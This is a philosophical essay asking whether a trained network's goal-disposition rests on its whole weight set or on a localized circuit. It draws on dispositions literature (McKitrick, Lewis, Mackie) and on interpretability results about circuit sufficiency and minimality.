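# Whole weight set or localized circuit: what grounds a goal-disposition in a trained network

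## Dispositions, causal bases and the parts of a network

A disposition is a tendency to respond in a characteristic way to a characteristic trigger. Fragility and solubility are standard examples, and some philosophers hold that beliefs and desires are also dispositions. On the usual view, a disposition rests on a causal basis, a property of the object that helps cause the response when the trigger occurs. A trained neural network that reliably steers towards some outcome also has a disposition. Its causal basis might be all of its weights, the numbers set by training, or a circuit, a small group of connected components that researchers identify by interfering with the network and observing what changes.

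### The fragile glass

A fragile glass breaks when something strikes it. The striking is the stimulus, and the breaking is the manifestation of its fragility. The glass is fragile even if nothing ever strikes it, because calling it fragile is a claim about what it would do if struck. In *The Metaphysics of Dispositions*, McKitrick (1999) describes how a blow warps the glass and strains its silicon bonds. Some of the bonds break, setting off a chain reaction that shatters the glass. This type of molecular bonding is the causal basis of the fragility.

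Dispositions and their bases do not correspond one to one. As McKitrick points out, a crystal wine glass and an eggshell are both fragile although their structures differ, while in metals electrical and thermal conductivity have the same basis. Similarly, two networks might behave alike on different bases, and one component of a network might contribute to several behaviours.

Philosophers dispute whether every disposition must have a basis distinct from itself. McKitrick thinks that some dispositions, such as those of electrons and other fundamental particles, may have none. A trained network's dispositions do have such a basis, since its response to an input follows from arithmetic on its weights.

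### Sufficient and causally operative

*Three theses about dispositions* (1982), by the philosophers Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson, gives the definition from which discussions of causal bases usually start. A causal basis is the property of the object, or complex of properties, that together with the stimulus "is the causally operative sufficient condition for the manifestation". For dispositions that manifest only with a certain probability, the basis has to be causally sufficient for that probability. This addition is useful for language models, which compute a probability for each possible next word and then usually pick one at random. One can treat the probabilities as the manifestation, and the weights and the input together determine them.

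The definition requires the basis to be both sufficient and causally operative, and a property can meet one requirement without meeting the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006), sufficiency means at least that, given the laws of nature, the manifestation must follow whenever an object has the property and undergoes the stimulus. To be causally operative, the basis must bring the manifestation about.

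A condition can be sufficient for an effect even if part of it contributes nothing to the effect. *The Material Mind*, a book on how mental properties relate to physical ones, gives the example of a red billiard ball that hits a white ball at rest and passes on its momentum. The red ball's momentum is responsible for the white ball's motion, and its colour is not. Yet the complex property of being red and having that momentum is sufficient for the motion, because whenever a ball with this property hits a white ball in that way, the white ball moves.

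Some philosophers keep only one of the demands. McKitrick counts any property of the object that is causally efficacious for the manifestation as a causal basis. *The Identity Theory* likewise takes the basis of a band's elasticity to be its having certain polymer chains, because these are causally efficacious when the band deforms and recovers. *On the Nature of Dispositions* instead requires only that the manifestation would follow if the triggering conditions occurred. Accounts also differ on how many bases a disposition can have. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson wrote of "the" sufficient condition, which suggests exactly one. The current encyclopedia entry gives their definition with "a" instead, and McKitrick sees no reason why an object should not have several bases for one disposition.

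A well-known objection to the sufficiency demand uses the example of a fragile glass that is wrapped in packing material and dropped. The glass does not break, yet most people would say that it is still fragile, and its molecular bonding has not changed. So the bonding and the fall are not sufficient for breaking. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* concludes that the 1982 definition is wrong as it stands, and proposes instead that a basis need only help to explain the breaking when the glass does break.

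The philosopher David Lewis suggested preserving sufficiency by including the absence of packing in the stimulus, so that the glass is disposed to break when struck without packing. McKitrick's terminology allows this, because her "circumstances of manifestation" include background conditions such as temperature and gravity as well as the blow. On this approach, a basis is sufficient only under certain background conditions, and someone has to specify them.

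Packing interferes from outside the glass, but Prior, Pargetter and Jackson also described interference from within. Suppose that all fragile objects share a certain bonding, but that a few objects with this bonding also have an internal structure that swamps its effect, so that they are not fragile. McKitrick has two replies. Such an object may still be fragile, with the extra structure merely hiding its fragility, much as packing does. If it really is not fragile, then by the 1982 definition the bonding was never the causal basis of fragility. This second reply is awkward for anyone who proposes a circuit as a causal basis, because the rest of the network is also inside the object. If some state of those other components would stop the circuit from producing the behaviour, her reasoning seems to disqualify the circuit.

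### Goal-dispositions

A language model that continues "The capital of France is" with "Paris" has a disposition with a narrow stimulus and a single manifestation. A disposition to steer towards an outcome can manifest in different actions in different situations. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) discusses the familiar example of a mouse that looks for cheese in a maze. The mouse goes left in one position and right in another, so no single movement is characteristic of it, but each movement brings it closer to the cheese.

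A goal-disposition in a network is a disposition to produce outputs that promote a certain outcome across a wide range of circumstances. Those circumstances are its stimulus, and its manifestation is whatever output promotes the outcome in each. The network has the goal-disposition if its output would promote the outcome in a large enough share of the circumstances, not necessarily all of them. This condition follows a proposal by the philosophers David Manley and Ryan Wasserman that an object has a disposition when it would give the manifestation in a suitable proportion of the relevant cases.

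The range C should contain only circumstances in which some outputs promote O and others do not. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine two mazes that fail this condition. One has no cheese, so every path is as good as any other and aimless wandering looks the same as a search. The other has a black hole in place of the cheese, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it turns. An observer could learn nothing about the mouse's goals in either maze. C should also be varied enough that no single output promotes O in every circumstance. Otherwise, a stuck key that always produced that output would count as having a goal.

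The definition resembles Robert Stalnaker's account of desire, which Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) quote in *AI Wellbeing*. On that account, someone who wants P is disposed to act in ways that would probably lead to P if their beliefs were true. The definition of a goal-disposition is less demanding because it doesn't mention beliefs, and a network can have one whether or not it desires anything. It also doesn't specify what is inside the network. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026), by contrast, uses "goals" to mean internal states that shape behaviour towards specific ends even when something disturbs the system. That usage makes an inner cause part of the meaning of "goal", whereas the nature of the inner cause is the open question here.

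Goal-dispositions come in degrees. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes a protocol by Chiappetta and Mahari, the Functional Intentionality Test, that grades them on a scale. At level 0 a system's behaviour is purely reactive. At level 3 it keeps its goals through distractions or moderate disturbance, and at level 4 it has robust policies that generalize across contexts. In the terms used above, a higher level corresponds roughly to a wider C.

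Philosophers call a disposition "multi-track" if it has many pairs of stimulus and manifestation. An electron's charge is a stock example, since the electron experiences a different force at each distance from another charge. *Powerful properties and the causal basis of dispositions* defends the view that an object with a multi-track disposition always has a property that contributes causally to its manifestations. This is easy to believe of charge, but a network might be more complicated. It could have one mechanism that works out what would promote O in any circumstance, or a separate mechanism for each type of circumstance it met in training. The two designs might behave identically over the range C. In the second design, the causal basis would be a collection of mechanisms, and a circuit that accounted for the behaviour in one type of circumstance would be only part of it.

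Rajcic and Søgaard are sceptical about attributing goals because they see no general way to tell similar goals apart. A mouse might want this cheese, any cheese, or just to stop being hungry, and a tennis player might aim to win or to win by a certain margin. They conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively. This is a real difficulty for anyone trying to discover what a network's goal is. It is less serious for a question about causal bases, because one can stipulate the outcome and the range of circumstances and then ask what in the network is responsible. The answer holds only for that stipulation, since "obtains cheese" and "obtains food" may have different bases in the same mouse.

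### Weights, activations and circuits

A simple layer of a neural network multiplies a list of input numbers x by a matrix W and applies a fixed function f, giving f(Wx). The entries of W are weights. Training adjusts them, and in ordinary use they then stay the same from one input to the next. The numbers in f(Wx) are activations, which the network computes for each input and which vary with it.

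Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes dispositional from occurrent beliefs and desires, which fits this division. A sleeping person still believes that Paris is the capital of France, but the belief is dispositional because it is not active. An attitude is occurrent when it is active at a given time. Chalmers says that in a neural network, the weights would encode dispositional attitudes and the activations occurrent ones. He makes this point in passing and does not argue for it, but a reason is easy to supply. A standing disposition has to last from one trigger to the next, and only the weights last that long. In the glass comparison, the weights correspond to the bonding and the activations to the strain that spreads through the glass after a blow.

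Weights do nothing without a program that combines them, so any claim about what they suffice for takes the network's architecture as given. Some goals of AI systems are also not in the weights at all. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss the inhabitants of a simulated town called Smallville, each of which consists of a language model and a text file of memories and aims. One inhabitant, whose file gave it the goal of planning a Valentine's Day party, went round the town inviting the others and asking what they would like to do there. That goal rests in part on a sentence in a file. The model's weights contribute a more general disposition to pursue whatever goal the text supplies. If a goal-disposition rested on the weights alone, the network would keep it when the text changed.

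Most current language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns a vector of numbers to each. The vector passes through a stack of layers, and each layer adds something to it. The running total at each position in the text is called the residual stream. Each layer adds to it through attention heads and an MLP ("multilayer perceptron") block. An attention head carries information between positions. It computes how strongly the current position should draw on each earlier one, and adds a mixture of information from those positions. An MLP block works on one position at a time. It multiplies the vector by a matrix, applies a nonlinear function, multiplies by another matrix and adds the result. Apart from some rescaling steps, a typical layer with n heads turns the vector r into r′ = r + a₁ + … + aₙ, where the a's are the outputs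 of the heads, and then turns r′ into r′ + m(r′), where m is the MLP block. After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector at the last position into a score for each possible next token, and these scores are converted into probabilities.

Every component adds its output to a common stream, so components in later layers receive what earlier ones have added. One can therefore draw the network as a graph, with attention heads and MLP blocks as nodes and a line from each component to every later one that its output can affect. A circuit is a small subgraph that researchers hold responsible for some behaviour. Chalmers gives the example of several attention heads chained together. For instance, a head in one layer might tag each word with the word before it, and a head in a later layer might use the tags to find an earlier occurrence of the current word and predict that the word that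 followed it then will come next. Researchers find circuits by ablation, which removes a component's contribution, and by activation patching, which replaces an activation with one from a run on another input.

The whole weight set meets the demand for sufficiency because, given the architecture and the input, it determines the output probabilities. It is doubtful, though, that the whole set is causally operative. A model that plays chess and also writes French verse may well have weights that affect the verse but none of its chess moves, and those weights would be as irrelevant to a causal account of its chess as the redness of the billiard ball. Researchers select a circuit because interfering with it changes the behaviour, which is good evidence that the circuit is operative. But its components take their inputs from a residual stream to which the rest of the network also adds, and those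 additions can determine whether the behaviour occurs. Anyone who follows McKitrick in asking only for causal efficacy can therefore accept the circuit, while the whole weight set is enough if the only requirement is sufficiency. Prior, Pargetter and Jackson asked for both, and neither candidate obviously provides both.

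## Sufficient, minimal and total bases

Whether a circuit produces a behaviour can depend on the state of the network's other components. The claim "this circuit is sufficient for the behaviour" is therefore incomplete until someone specifies which states of those components it covers, much as "this glass breaks when dropped" is incomplete until someone rules out packing material.

### Sufficiency relative to the rest

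Let P be a set of parts of a network, and let b be a setting of the rest of the network, meaning a state the rest might be in during a test, such as running normally or contributing nothing. Let f(x; P, b) be the network's output on stimulus x when the parts in P operate normally and the rest is in setting b. Let M be the set of outputs that count as the manifestation. P is sufficient for M on x, relative to a range B of settings, if f(x; P, b) is in M for every b in B.

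"Relative sufficiency" is a convenient way to put philosophers' question about causal bases and neural network researchers' question about circuits in the same words, though it is not an established term in either field. It also extends to goal-dispositions, for which M changes with the circumstances and P has to meet the condition in a large enough share of those circumstances.

If P is sufficient relative to B, it is also sufficient relative to any smaller range inside B, since there are fewer settings under which it could fail. At the extreme, B might contain only the state that the rest of the network is in when the intact network processes x. Every part, including one that does nothing, is then sufficient for whatever the network does, because f(x; P, b) is the intact network's output. A claim of sufficiency is informative only if B includes settings in which the rest of the network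 is not operating as usual.

The whole network is the only set whose sufficiency can be assessed without specifying a range of settings for the remaining parts. If P contains every part, no parts remain to be set, and f(x; P, b) reduces to the ordinary output f(x). For any smaller set, one has to specify the settings of the remaining parts under which it is sufficient. Some sets might be sufficient under all settings, which is the most demanding range.

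Brain researchers face the same question. Noë and Thompson (2004) quote a 1983 passage in which Teller and Pugh consider which neurons immediately give rise to a visual perception. Teller and Pugh exclude the retina, because the perception would presumably still occur without it if one could stimulate the right neurons properly. In effect, they treat those neurons as sufficient when something else supplies signals in place of the retina. It does not follow that the neurons would be sufficient if nothing replaced it.

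In *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, Hadad, Katz and Bassan (2026) give the published definition closest to relative sufficiency. They call a circuit "patching-robust" if, on each of a list of reference inputs, its output stays within a tolerance δ of the full network's output for every activation pattern that the rest of the network could take on inputs from some continuous region. In the notation above, B is the set of those activation patterns, and M is the set of outputs within δ of the full network's output. This is stricter than requiring only the behaviour if some outputs outside M would still count as the behaviour.

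Hadad and colleagues compared this standard with two common tests that use a single setting. They looked for circuits in small vision networks by setting the rest of the network to zero or to its average activations. They then checked the circuits over a whole range of settings with a verifier, a program that proves bounds on a network's output. On images of handwritten digits, 58% of the circuits found with zeros passed, as did 56% of those found with averages. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, 46% and 33% passed. When the search required a proof at every step, all the resulting circuits passed, and they were about as small as the others. So a circuit's sufficiency at one setting is poor evidence that it is sufficient over a range, even though similarly small circuits that are sufficient over the range exist. However, a search with proofs took about an hour and a half on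 CIFAR-10, compared with a fraction of a second without them, and verifiers cannot yet handle the largest current models.

Whether a part is sufficient also depends on what counts as the manifestation M. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) tested a published circuit in a simulation of 4,604 neurons that control a fly's walking. The circuit has 148 of these neurons: one that receives the stimulus, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons, which link other neurons. They held everything else at zero and ran the circuit with 32 random draws of the simulation's parameters. In all 32, it produced a rhythm strong enough to count as walking by the published threshold. But if M is a rhythm score no more than 0.05 below that of the intact simulation, the circuit is sufficient only on average, because its mean loss was 0.017 but its loss in the worst draw was 0.33. Mahdavi and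 colleagues also distinguish holding a neuron at zero from blocking its outgoing connections and from deleting it, since a set of neurons might be sufficient under one of these interventions and not under another.

### The total basis

A disposition's total basis is everything in the network that could contribute to its manifestation. For a trained network, this is the whole weight set.

This idea has a precedent in the philosophy of mind. Wilson (2001), in *Two Views of Realization*, takes up Sydney Shoemaker's distinction between the core and total realizations of a property. The core realization is a state of the part that most obviously plays a crucial causal role. For a blood pressure of 120/80, it might be the condition of the heart and arteries, which does not guarantee that pressure because the rest of the circulatory system also affects it. The total realization is a state of the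 whole system that includes the core and is sufficient for the property. Realization concerns what makes a property present, whereas a causal basis helps produce a manifestation, but the relation between part and whole is similar. A circuit resembles a core realization. According to Wilson, people's choice of core depends partly on their questions and background information, and researchers' choice of circuit may depend on similar things.

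Wilson's total realizations do not include everything. The length of a person's toenails does not help realize their blood pressure, because it is not part of their circulatory system. Oxygen in the air is also excluded. Circulation would soon fail without it, but it is a background condition and not a state of the system. In a neural network, the architecture and the program that runs it are background conditions too. It is harder to say which parts of a network are irrelevant in the way toenails are. Anatomists can say where the circulatory system ends, but a trained network does not come divided into systems with known functions. A weight therefore stays in the total basis for a behaviour until someone shows that it is irrelevant to that behaviour.

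The total basis is sufficient for the manifestation by default. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025), a study of the parts of language models that predict the next token from the current one alone, notes that a full model is technically necessary and sufficient for everything it does, but not minimal for many of those behaviours. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* (2020) defines a class of sub-circuits that behave like the whole circuit when the remaining neurons are silent, and the whole circuit always belongs to this class. This kind of sufficiency reveals little about any one behaviour, because the same set of weights is sufficient for all of them.

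### Two kinds of minimality

A sufficient set of parts is minimal by inclusion if no smaller set inside it is also sufficient. It is minimal by size if no sufficient set in the network has fewer parts. Both definitions need a uniform rule for parts outside the set, such as "everything outside the set contributes zero", because different sets leave out different parts.

A set that is minimal by size is also minimal by inclusion, since a smaller sufficient set inside it would have fewer parts. The converse is false, as an example shows. *Unifying Formal Explanations* (2026) gives the formula "x₁, or both x₂ and x₃", with all three variables true. Fixing x₁ as true is enough to make the formula true. Fixing both x₂ and x₃ is also enough, but fixing only one of them is not. Both sets are therefore minimal by inclusion, but only the first is minimal by size.

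Minimality by size is much harder to establish, because one has to rule out every smaller set in the network. In the fly circuit, Mahdavi and colleagues kept the stimulus neuron and the motor neurons, and removed the three interneurons one or two at a time. Each removal destroyed the walking rhythm in all 32 draws, so the circuit is minimal by inclusion when the other 145 neurons are fixed. They did not test every other set of 146 or 147 neurons, so a smaller circuit with different interneurons might exist.

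Definitions by inclusion are common outside computer science. Chalmers, in a passage that Noë and Thompson quote, calls a neural system minimally sufficient for a conscious state if its states are sufficient for it and the states of no proper part are. Mackie (1965), in *Causes and Conditions*, applies the idea to ordinary causes. In his example, a short-circuit causes a house fire, but would not have done so without inflammable material nearby, or with a sprinkler in the right place. Mackie calls these three factors together a minimal sufficient condition because none is redundant, though he simplifies and a full list would be longer. The fire could also have started in other ways, so one result may have several minimal sufficient conditions.

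On the account McKitrick favours, a causally efficacious property is one that belongs to a set of properties that is sufficient for the effect, given the laws of nature, and has no sufficient proper subset. This minimality condition matters for the choice between the whole weight set and a circuit. If we remove whatever is redundant from a sufficient basis, such as the redness of the billiard ball, the remainder might be both sufficient and causally operative, as Prior, Pargetter and Jackson's 1982 definition requires.

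McKitrick admits that the account is incomplete. Suppose a refrigerator hums and also has the property that, if it hums, it cools its contents. These two properties are jointly sufficient for cooling and neither is sufficient alone, so humming counts as efficacious, although it does nothing to keep the food cold. She suggests that admitting only natural properties into the set could exclude such cases. Limiting a network's parts to attention heads, MLP blocks or weights imposes a similar restriction, because it leaves out contrived conditional properties.

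### A network of four parts

A very small network shows how these definitions can come apart. In this example, the letters A to D name parts of the network. The stimulus s is either 0 or 1, and each part adds a number to a running total:

- A adds s.
- B always adds 1.
- C adds s.
- D subtracts s.

The network acts if the total is at least 2. When s = 1, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the network acts. When s = 0, only B contributes, so the total is 1 and the network does not act. The network is therefore disposed to act in response to s = 1.

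Now suppose every part outside the chosen set is off, meaning it contributes zero. With s = 1, the results are as follows.

| Parts running | Total | Does the network act? |
|---|---|---|
| Any one of A, B and C | 1 | No |
| D alone | −1 | No |
| Any two of A, B and C | 2 | Yes |
| D and one other part | 0 | No |
| A, B and C | 3 | Yes |
| D and two other parts | 1 | No |
| All four | 2 | Yes |

The pairs {A, B}, {A, C} and {B, C} are each sufficient, but no single part is. All three pairs are minimal by inclusion and by size, so neither criterion picks out one of them as the basis of the disposition. Each pair also matches the whole network when s = 0, since the total is then at most 1. McKitrick's account allows for more than one minimal set, as she points out that nothing guarantees a unique one. Experiments are needed to determine whether trained networks have several minimal bases for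 one behaviour.

The number of minimal bases also depends on how one divides the network. If a researcher treated A and D as a single component, that component would contribute s − s = 0, and {B, C} would be the only minimal basis. Under a finer division, A might turn out to consist of one unit that adds 3s and another that subtracts 2s. The first unit would then be sufficient by itself, and {A, B} would no longer be minimal. Mackie notes in a footnote that a condition can be minimally sufficient at one level of analysis and not at another.

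Adding D to any of the three pairs brings the total down to 1, and the network no longer acts. A larger set can therefore fail where a smaller one inside it succeeds. Hadad and colleagues call a test of circuits "monotonic" if any circuit that passes still passes when parts are added. In practice, additions are not always harmful. Mahdavi and colleagues added 73 randomly chosen neurons to the 148 in the fly simulation, and the larger sets still produced walking in every draw.

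When a test is not monotonic, removing parts one at a time can be misleading. If A is switched off while the other three parts are running, the total falls to 1 and the network stops acting. The same happens with B and with C, so each of them appears indispensable, although any one of them can be removed once D is off. *The PSPACE-hardness of understanding neural circuits* defines a set of neurons as "vital" if it overlaps with every sub-circuit that shows the behaviour. By this standard A is not vital, because {B, C} works without it.

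This affects a standard circuit search, which tests each part of a network once and discards it if the behaviour survives without it. If the search takes the four parts in alphabetical order, it keeps A, B and C, because D is still running when it tests them, and then discards D. The resulting set, {A, B, C}, is sufficient but not minimal, since a second pass would discard A and leave {B, C}. Hadad and colleagues prove that a single pass always ends in a set that is minimal by inclusion if the test is monotonic.

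Repeated passes are not always enough either. Hadad and colleagues describe a toy network that combines the outputs of its parts by exclusive-or, which gives 1 when an odd number of them are 1. The correct answer is the input x₂. One part outputs x₂, and two others both output a different input, x₁. The two copies of x₁ cancel out, so the three parts together give the right answer. Removing only one copy leaves the other to corrupt the answer, and removing the first part loses x₂. Both copies can be removed together without changing the answer, even though no part can be removed alone.

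Hadad and colleagues also work out when a test is monotonic. Roughly, the range of settings has to include the states that the parts outside the circuit take in normal operation, in any combination. A part added to the circuit starts to behave normally, so if the range already covered its normal state, the smaller circuit has in effect passed the test with that part running. The four-part example violates this condition because, when s = 1, D normally contributes −1, but the test of {A, B} sets D only to zero. Adding D to the set therefore puts it in a state that the test never covered.

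D belongs to the total basis but to none of the minimal ones. It affects the total whenever s = 1, whereas a weight that affects only a model's French verse is idle when the model plays chess. But D works against the action, which makes it hard to regard the whole network as the causal basis if every part of a basis has to be operative in bringing about the manifestation. *In defence of causal bases* (2008) quotes Malzkorn's definition alongside the 1982 one. Malzkorn describes a basis as a property that is "causally active in bringing about the manifestation". D is causally active but doesn't meet this definition, because it doesn't help bring about the manifestation.

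The pairs have a different problem, which Mackie's treatment of absences shows. The absence of a sprinkler is as much a part of the condition for the fire as the short-circuit is. Similarly, the full condition for {A, B} to produce the action includes D being off, as do the conditions for the other two pairs. When the intact network acts, however, D is running, so none of these three conditions holds. The minimal condition that does hold is that A, B and C are all running, which is enough whether D is on or off. Mackie counts a factor as the cause on a particular occasion only if the other factors in its minimal condition were also present. A researcher who found {A, B} by switching off the other parts, and then cited this pair as the full explanation of why the intact network acts, would be relying on a condition that was not met.

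## The case for the whole weight set

If a small set of parts is sufficient only while other parts are off, one might take all the weights together as the causal basis. One argument for this starts from what a complete cause has to include, and another from how a small trained network stores information.

### Complete causes

In *Finkish Dispositions* (1997), Lewis imagines a sorcerer who would make a fragile glass unbreakable the moment anything hit it. The glass is an exact duplicate of other fragile glasses from the same production line, so it is fragile, yet a blow would not break it. Lewis concludes that fragility cannot simply consist in the fact that a blow would break the glass. He asks instead what would happen if something struck the glass and the glass kept B, the property that makes it fragile.

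B also has to be a complete cause in a certain sense. Suppose that breaking requires two properties, B and B′, and that a glass has only B, so it is not fragile. Suppose also that a blow would instantly give it B′, so that it would break. B would be one of the causes of the breaking, and without a further condition it would count as a basis for fragility in a glass that is not fragile. Lewis therefore requires the stimulus and B to form an "x-complete cause" of the response, where x is the object. Such a cause is complete with regard to the object's intrinsic properties, which are those that any exact duplicate would share, but it may omit things outside the object.

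Applied to a network, this requirement yields an argument for the whole weight set:

1. A causal basis, together with the stimulus, leaves out no intrinsic property of the network that contributes to the response.
2. Every weight contributes to the response.
3. The causal basis therefore includes every weight.

The first premise uses "complete" in a stronger sense than Handfield does in *The metaphysics of dispositions and causes*, where x-completeness means that the manifestation requires no other intrinsic properties of the object. A part can contribute to the manifestation without being required for it. In the four-part network, A, B and C are enough for the action whether D is on or off, so they meet Handfield's condition without D, even though D changes the total.

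One of Lewis's examples also favours the modest reading. He describes a glass with two intrinsic properties, B and B*. B is a complete basis for breaking under a blow, while B* is a complete basis for losing B under a blow, and so for not breaking. A complete basis can therefore leave out an intrinsic property that works against the response.

McKitrick has since rejected the requirement that a disposition's stimulus and causal basis together form an x-complete cause of the manifestation. Someone might agree with her because of examples like a glass's temperature, which is intrinsic to the glass and can affect whether the glass shatters. Most people would still name the bonding as the basis of fragility, not the bonding plus the temperature. By the same reasoning, a circuit could be the basis of a behaviour even if the behaviour also required suitable values for other weights. But without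 the requirement, the glass with B but not B′ becomes a problem again, and some other condition has to prevent B from counting as a basis for fragility.

Whether every weight contributes depends on the network. The best-known reason for thinking so comes from an experiment with a very small one.

### Sixteen sentences in one network

Ramsey, Stich and Garon (1990), in *Connectionism, Eliminativism and the Future of Folk Psychology*, trained a network to classify sentences such as "Dogs have fur" and "Fish have fleas" as true or false. They encoded each sentence as 16 digits, eight for the animal and eight for what it is supposed to have. The network has 16 input units, one for each digit, four hidden units and one output unit. Each hidden unit adds up its weighted inputs and a constant called a bias, and the output unit does the same with the hidden units' outputs. An output near 1 means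 "true" and one near 0 means "false".

Network A was trained on ten true sentences and six false ones until its output was above 0.9 for every true sentence and below 0.1 for every false one. It also correctly accepted "Cats have legs" and rejected "Cats have scales", which were not on the training list. Network B learned the same sixteen sentences plus "Fish have eggs".

Ramsey and colleagues contrasted these networks with the everyday view of beliefs and desires as separate causes. Suppose Alice wants to send some e-mail and talk to her research assistant, and she can do both at her office. When she goes there, people assume there is a fact about whether one desire, the other, or both caused her to go. Ramsey and colleagues argue that nothing in Network A corresponds to this. Many weights contribute to each answer, and each weight helps encode many sentences, so it makes no sense to ask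 whether the network's record of one particular sentence helped cause an answer. Networks A and B differ in many places, and no identifiable group of differences corresponds to the extra sentence.

Ramsey and colleagues concluded that if networks like these are the right account of human memory, there are no beliefs as people ordinarily understand them. One of their replies to critics comes close to showing that the whole weight set is a causal basis, though that was not their aim. The critics suggested that a belief might be a disposition to produce a certain pattern of activation. Ramsey and colleagues answered that the state underlying one such disposition is functionally inseparable from the state underlying another. If no part of the network belongs to one disposition rather than another, the whole weight set seems to be the only remaining candidate for the basis of each.

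That inference fails if two dispositions can rest on different sets of weights with a large overlap. The digit codes show that they do in Network A, assuming that each input unit takes its digit as its value and connects to all four hidden units, as is usual in this design. An input unit affects a hidden unit by adding its value times the weight between them, so a unit whose digit is 0 adds nothing. The code for "Dogs have fur" is 11000011 00001111, which has eight zeros, so changing 32 of the 64 weights between the input and hidden units would not affect the answer. For "Fish have fins", coded 11110000 00001100, the same is true of a different set of 40 weights.

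One can also add a sentence without disturbing the others. The ninth digit is 0 in all sixteen original sentences and 1 in "Fish have eggs", so changing only Network A's four weights from the ninth input unit leaves all sixteen original answers exactly the same. With the right four values, "Fish have eggs" puts each hidden unit in the same state as "Dogs have fur" does, so the output is also the same, above 0.9.

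This edit would also affect the network's answers to other sentences about eggs, and it does not show how training stored the sentence in Network B. But it weakens the comparison between the two networks. Training usually starts from random weights, so two networks can differ in many places even after learning the same list. The widespread differences between A and B are therefore poor evidence that the extra sentence had to be spread over all the weights. Ramsey and colleagues admitted that networks like theirs might encode sentences separately in some way nobody had noticed, and that discovering this would seriously undermine their argument. They thought their critics had to show that this was likely.

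The four altered weights account for the difference between the edited network and the original, but they make the network accept "Fish have eggs" only in combination with the weights from the other six active inputs and those leading to the output unit. The four weights are therefore not a causal basis for accepting it by themselves. A small change can give a network a new disposition whose basis is much larger than the change.

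### Separate causes without separate parts

The philosopher Andy Clark replied that one can tell causes apart in such a network without finding a separate part for each. In *Do True Believers Exist?*, Stich says Clark's test is whether the agent would have acted without the belief. Someone who sees a car crash and phones for help would not have phoned without believing there had been a crash, but would have phoned without believing that cats have fur. So the belief about the crash caused the call and the belief about cats did not, however the brain stores them.

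Stich objects that this test gives the wrong result when there is a backup cause. In his example, a detective could infer that a butler is lying from either his belief about a closed hotel or his belief about a cancelled train. Suppose he reasons from the train. Without that belief, he might have thought of the hotel and drawn the same conclusion, so the test would wrongly imply that the belief about the train was not a cause. Handfield describes a similar difficulty for theories of causation in general. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first and smashes it. Her throw is the cause, although Billy's rock would have broken the bottle without it.

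Clark's test may still work well enough where there is no backup. It shows which beliefs matter to an action, but not what in the network each belief rests on, which is the question here. Two beliefs could pass and fail the test on different occasions and still both rest on the whole weight set.

Forster and Saidel (1994), in *Connectionism and the fate of folk psychology*, challenge the argument more directly. They take it to assume that when the units and connections encoding one representation are causally active, every other representation they encode is causally active too. They offer a counterexample, which Egan (1995), in *Folk Psychology and Cognitive Architecture*, describes as a very simple network in which one can add or delete a single representation even though its storage is distributed. If the separable features of the network turned out to be local, the counterexample would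 not affect the argument, which is about distributed storage.

Egan's own criticism does not depend on that network. Even if no belief has its own discrete part of the network, beliefs could still have separate causal roles unless a cause has to be a discrete part, and Ramsey and colleagues gave no argument that it does. She compares beliefs to the gene for sickle cell anaemia, which geneticists treat as one thing with a distinct effect, although the chemical structures that make it up may have no distinct role in biochemistry. Similarly, a goal-disposition might have its own basis in some property of the weights taken together, even if no weights belonged to it alone.

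### Idle weights and shared bases

When Network A accepts "Dogs have fur", half of the weights from its input units are as causally irrelevant as the billiard ball's redness is to the collision. A defender of the whole set could reply that a goal-disposition covers many more circumstances than a single sentence does, and that more weights will play a role in some of them. This is true, but some weights may still be idle in all of them. In Network A, the ninth and tenth digits are both 0 in every sentence on the original list, so the eight weights from those two input units don't affect any of the sixteen answers.

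The defender could also exclude the idle weights and call the remainder the basis. The basis would then be a large part of the set rather than the whole, and it might still include weights that work against the behaviour, as D does in the network of four parts. If Lewis is right that B is a complete basis for breaking without B*, the basis need not include the opposing weights either.

Another difficulty is that all of a network's dispositions would have the same basis, including, for example, its disposition to win at chess and its disposition to write French verse. Dispositions can share a basis, as electrical and thermal conductivity do in metals, McKitrick notes. How serious the difficulty is depends on what a disposition is, and Lewis describes two views. On the first, David Armstrong's, a disposition is identical to its causal basis. The chess and verse dispositions would then be the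 same disposition, which is clearly wrong, since a model could have either without the other.

Prior, Pargetter and Jackson instead took a disposition to be the property of having some suitable basis or other. One set of weights can be a suitable basis for two dispositions, so on their view there is no contradiction in treating the whole set as the basis of every goal. But doing so doesn't explain why a model pursues one goal rather than another, or how to remove one goal and leave the model's other abilities intact, because the answer would be "all the weights" for every goal. The shared basis in metals is more informative. It helps explain why good conductors of electricity also tend to conduct heat well, and it is not the basis of everything else that metals do.

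The exact weights are also too specific. Lewis describes a glass that has one basis for fragility but would switch to another as soon as it was struck. The glass would still break, but the breaking would not manifest its earlier fragility, because the basis would have changed. If the basis of a goal-disposition were the exact set of weights, any change to a weight, however slight, would likewise replace the basis. One more training step, or rounding the weights to save memory, would do this even if the network behaved exactly as before.

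### A region of weight space

A less specific basis would avoid some of these problems. The philosopher Stephen Yablo argued that a cause should be proportional to its effect, roughly that it should include what the effect depends on and no unnecessary detail. In his example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things pecks at a scarlet one. The object's redness is a better candidate for the cause than its scarlet shade, because the pigeon would have pecked at any other shade of red.

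To apply this idea to a network, we can treat each possible setting of its n weights as a point in n-dimensional space. Let G be the set of points at which the network, with its architecture unchanged, would promote the outcome O in a large enough share of the circumstances C. The proposed causal basis is the property of having weights somewhere in G, rather than having these exact weights.

For example, suppose a network adds w₁s and w₂s and acts if the total is at least 2. The disposition to act when s = 1 corresponds to the region where w₁ + w₂ ≥ 2. Small changes to the weights usually leave the network inside this region, so they do not change the basis. An idle weight, such as one that multiplies an input that is always 0, can take any value without moving the network out of the region. Different goals correspond to different regions, and a network with two goals has weights in the overlap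 between them. The proposal therefore gives each goal its own basis without assigning it separate weights, as Egan's argument allows.

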